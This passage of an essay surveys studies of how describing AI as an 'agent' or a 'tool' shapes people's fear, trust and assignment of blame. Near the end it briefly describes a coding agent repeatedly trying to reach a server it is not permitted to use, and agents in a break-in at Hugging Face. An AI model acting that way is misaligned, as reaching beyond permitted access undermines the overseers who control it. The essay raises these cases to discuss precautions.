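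The paper concludes that even the best uses of AI inherently erode perceived control. "Inherently" is too strong, because people might feel differently after years of using a service that works and lets them appeal. The experiment varied whether the government used AI, not whether anyone called the AI an agent. It shows that people can feel a loss of control when software does routine paperwork.

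People can also dislike it when a machine takes the initiative. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) compared help that people had asked for with help that arrived before they asked. Unrequested help threatened people's view of themselves more (an average rating of 2.76, against 2.10 for requested help) and made them less willing to adopt it. But the increase in threat was larger when the helper was human. Much of the reaction may therefore be ordinary irritation at unrequested help, whether it comes from a machine or a person.

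There is less evidence about people who use real agents. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) observed 20 sessions in which students delegated tasks to a general-purpose AI agent. In a screening survey of 64 students, most of whom studied computer science, 42% were comfortable sharing control with such a system and 33% preferred mostly manual control. Only 6% wanted to delegate everything, and 5% wanted to do everything by hand. These students knew AI well, so unfamiliarity with technology is unlikely to explain their caution. But people can want to keep some control without being afraid of the agent.

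### "Agent" or "instrument"

The grammar of a sentence can affect whom we blame. In a well-known experiment, people who read that Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" held her more responsible for the resulting fire than people who read that "the candle toppled". In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) tested whether wording has a similar effect when AI is involved.

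In one experiment, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous home remedy for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the remedy. In the instrument version, the program generated a recommendation, and the company that built it was more prominent. The students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

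The average rating for the AI was almost the same in both versions, 49.9 and 49.1. Petersen and Almor found an effect of the wording only when they took the students' experience into account. Students who knew little about AI gave it more responsibility in the agent version (p = 0.032), while more experienced students did not. The researchers suggest that people rely more on how a machine is described when they have no other way to make sense of it.

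They also report that the agent version led people to hold the company less responsible, whatever their experience. This would be the more troubling result, but it depends on the statistical model. The company's simple average rating was slightly higher in the agent version, 72.1 against 69.3. Petersen and Almor reply that averages are misleading here because the ratings bunched around values such as 0, 50 and 100. That is a fair reason to use another method, but when the method reverses the direction of a difference, the result needs repeating with more people.

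Other studies of wording effects have also had mixed results. Petersen and Almor cite a study in which factory workers thought a robot more human-like when they read that "Paul" waits patiently during lunch than when they read that "UR-5" is switched to idle mode. The same team could not repeat the result with technology students. Petersen (2025), in *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, reports further experiments in which agentive wording led people to assign AI more responsibility for both good and bad outcomes.

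Calling a machine a tool may not stop people from holding it responsible. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people strongly regarded AI assistants as tools but still held them partly responsible, which people don't do with an ordinary car. They did so even when the assistants had only given advice.

None of this measures fear, since a person can blame a careless waiter without being afraid of him. Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they call the same AI system an "agent" for some people and a "tool" for others, keep everything else the same, and then ask how worried people are about losing control of it. Appel and colleagues came close, but they described robots with different abilities and measured eeriness rather than worry about losing control.

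Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each group. If the word had as much effect as Corion's autonomy, that would be

16 / 0.28² ≈ 200.

Petersen and Almor had about 60 people in each group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.5 reliably but not a smaller one.

### Misplaced trust

Hattiangadi's worry about misplaced trust is almost the opposite of fear. If she is right, talk of agency could make people less careful.

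The best survey evidence comes from *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025). Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers asked over 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like..." and sorted most of the answers into 20 groups. The most common answers compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%). Others compared it to an assistant (8%), a god (1%) or a thief (0.5%).

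To measure how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it":

A = log [P(he or she) / P(it)].

Comparing AI to a teacher gives a positive score because "He is a teacher" is a more natural sentence than "It is a teacher", while comparing it to a calculator gives a negative score. The share of metaphors with positive scores rose by 34% over the period, as people increasingly compared AI to teachers, friends and assistants.

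People who used more human-like metaphors for AI tended to trust it more, which fits Hattiangadi's worry. But the perceived warmth and competence of the metaphor predicted trust better than its human-likeness did. For example, people who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, even though a thief is human. Women also used more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less. Trust seems to depend more on what kind of person people imagine than on whether they imagine a person at all.

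Age, sex, ethnicity, use of AI and survey date together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and what they implied raised this to 21%. Cheng and colleagues say that their data can't show cause and effect. People who find AI useful may trust it first and call it a friend later. Human-likeness is also not the same as agency, since a homing torpedo pursues a target but doesn't seem human because of it.

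People can trust a particular machine and still fear machines in general. For example, someone can let an assistant answer her email and still worry about what AI will do to her grandchildren. Cheng and colleagues asked about trust and willingness to use AI, while Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AI might harm people, so their results don't conflict.

More explanation may not reduce misplaced trust in a system. According to Facal, Korosec-Serfaty presented research at the symposium suggesting that transparency and explanations can strengthen the impression that a system reasons. She found that people think more critically when they are unsure about a system's recommendation. A program that warns users it might be wrong may therefore be safer to rely on than one that always offers a fluent explanation.

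### Suspecting real people of being machines

Morin-Martel is concerned about how convincing machines affect relations between people, a problem he calls "agentic distrust". As it gets harder to tell a person from a language model, we may suspect that whoever is writing to us isn't an agent. We would then stop expecting explanations or apologies from them and simply try to manage them.

Suppose a bank clerk sends a customer a polite but rather stiff reply. The customer assumes it came from a bot and answers with abuse. Insulting a bot would have done little harm, but he has insulted a person who was trying to help.

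Neither the Corion experiments nor the survey of metaphors can detect this, because they measure what people think of machines. Researchers could instead tell half the participants in online conversations that their partner might be a machine, though every partner is human, and compare how politely the two groups behave. If Morin-Martel is right, avoiding the word "agent" wouldn't help much, since the suspicion comes from how well machines imitate us.

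### When the people drop out of view

In *AI Anxiety* (2017), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued that fear of AI grows when people overlook the humans and institutions around a system. The sentence "the algorithm rejected her loan", for instance, makes the software sound like a judge who can't be questioned. "The bank set its software to reject anyone without a permanent job" describes the same event, but shows her whom to complain to and what the bank could change.

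Hornborg objected that treating artefacts as agents hides the people behind them, and Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* objects on similar grounds to saying that a system "decided" something. Ivey Business Journal's *Learning Agency in an AI World* describes a conference where the business scholar Isam Faik said that people who think they are ceding power to a machine may be ceding it to whoever owns the machine and controls its data.

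If Johnson and Verdicchio are right, mentioning the people behind an AI system should reduce fear. The two versions of the Dr. A.I. story differed in how visible the company was, but Petersen and Almor asked only about responsibility, not fear. The study of AI in government is some evidence that Johnson and Verdicchio's diagnosis is incomplete. Everyone knew a government was in charge, but people still felt they had less control. Corion also has a boss, who makes it work overtime in every version of the story, yet the autonomous Corion still made readers more worried about AI.

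Johnson and Verdicchio could answer that naming an institution isn't enough, because a citizen can argue with an official in person but may never find out who chose a program's settings. That seems right, but it changes the argument. She is then afraid because she has noticed that the people responsible are hard to reach, which may be true, not because she has forgotten that they exist.

### When fear is justified

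Participants at the Montreal symposium disagreed about whether describing AI in terms of agency helps to communicate the dangers of advanced systems or distracts from more immediate problems. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety at HEC Montréal, gave reasons to think it helps. She listed observable signs of agency, similar to Dung's dimensions. Signs such as planning far ahead and acting directly on the world matter to anyone who has to control a system.

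Suppose a company's coding agent keeps trying to reach a server it isn't allowed to use. Engineers who hear that the software has a fault may block only that one connection, but they are more likely to check for other routes if they hear that an agent is trying to reach the server. The second description may worry them more, but it also leads them to take a better precaution. In the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, "software fault" would have been a poor description of what the agents were doing.

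The experiments therefore test whether a word raises fear, not whether that fear is warranted. A sign that reads "dangerous dog" makes visitors more nervous than one that reads "dog", but finding out whether they should be nervous requires examining the dog. Corion doesn't exist, so nobody's fear of it could be accurate or mistaken. If a robot really could disregard commands, the people whom Złotowski and colleagues alarmed would have had good reason to be alarmed.

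A useful warning makes people more careful about dangerous systems than about harmless ones. Imagine that researchers showed people a mixture of both, and that specialists had already established which were which:

| How the word "agent" works | People refuse a dangerous system | People refuse a harmless system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only frightens | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| It informs | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

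These figures are invented, but they show why people's average level of fear isn't enough to tell whether they are making good decisions. If half the systems are dangerous, the two groups have similar average refusal rates, 60% and 55%, but only the second group is deciding well.

Brookings points out that companies have strong incentives to market ordinary data processing as intelligent or agentic. If a program that sorts invoices and a program that can break into other people's computers are both sold as "agents", customers can't use the label to tell which one needs watching.
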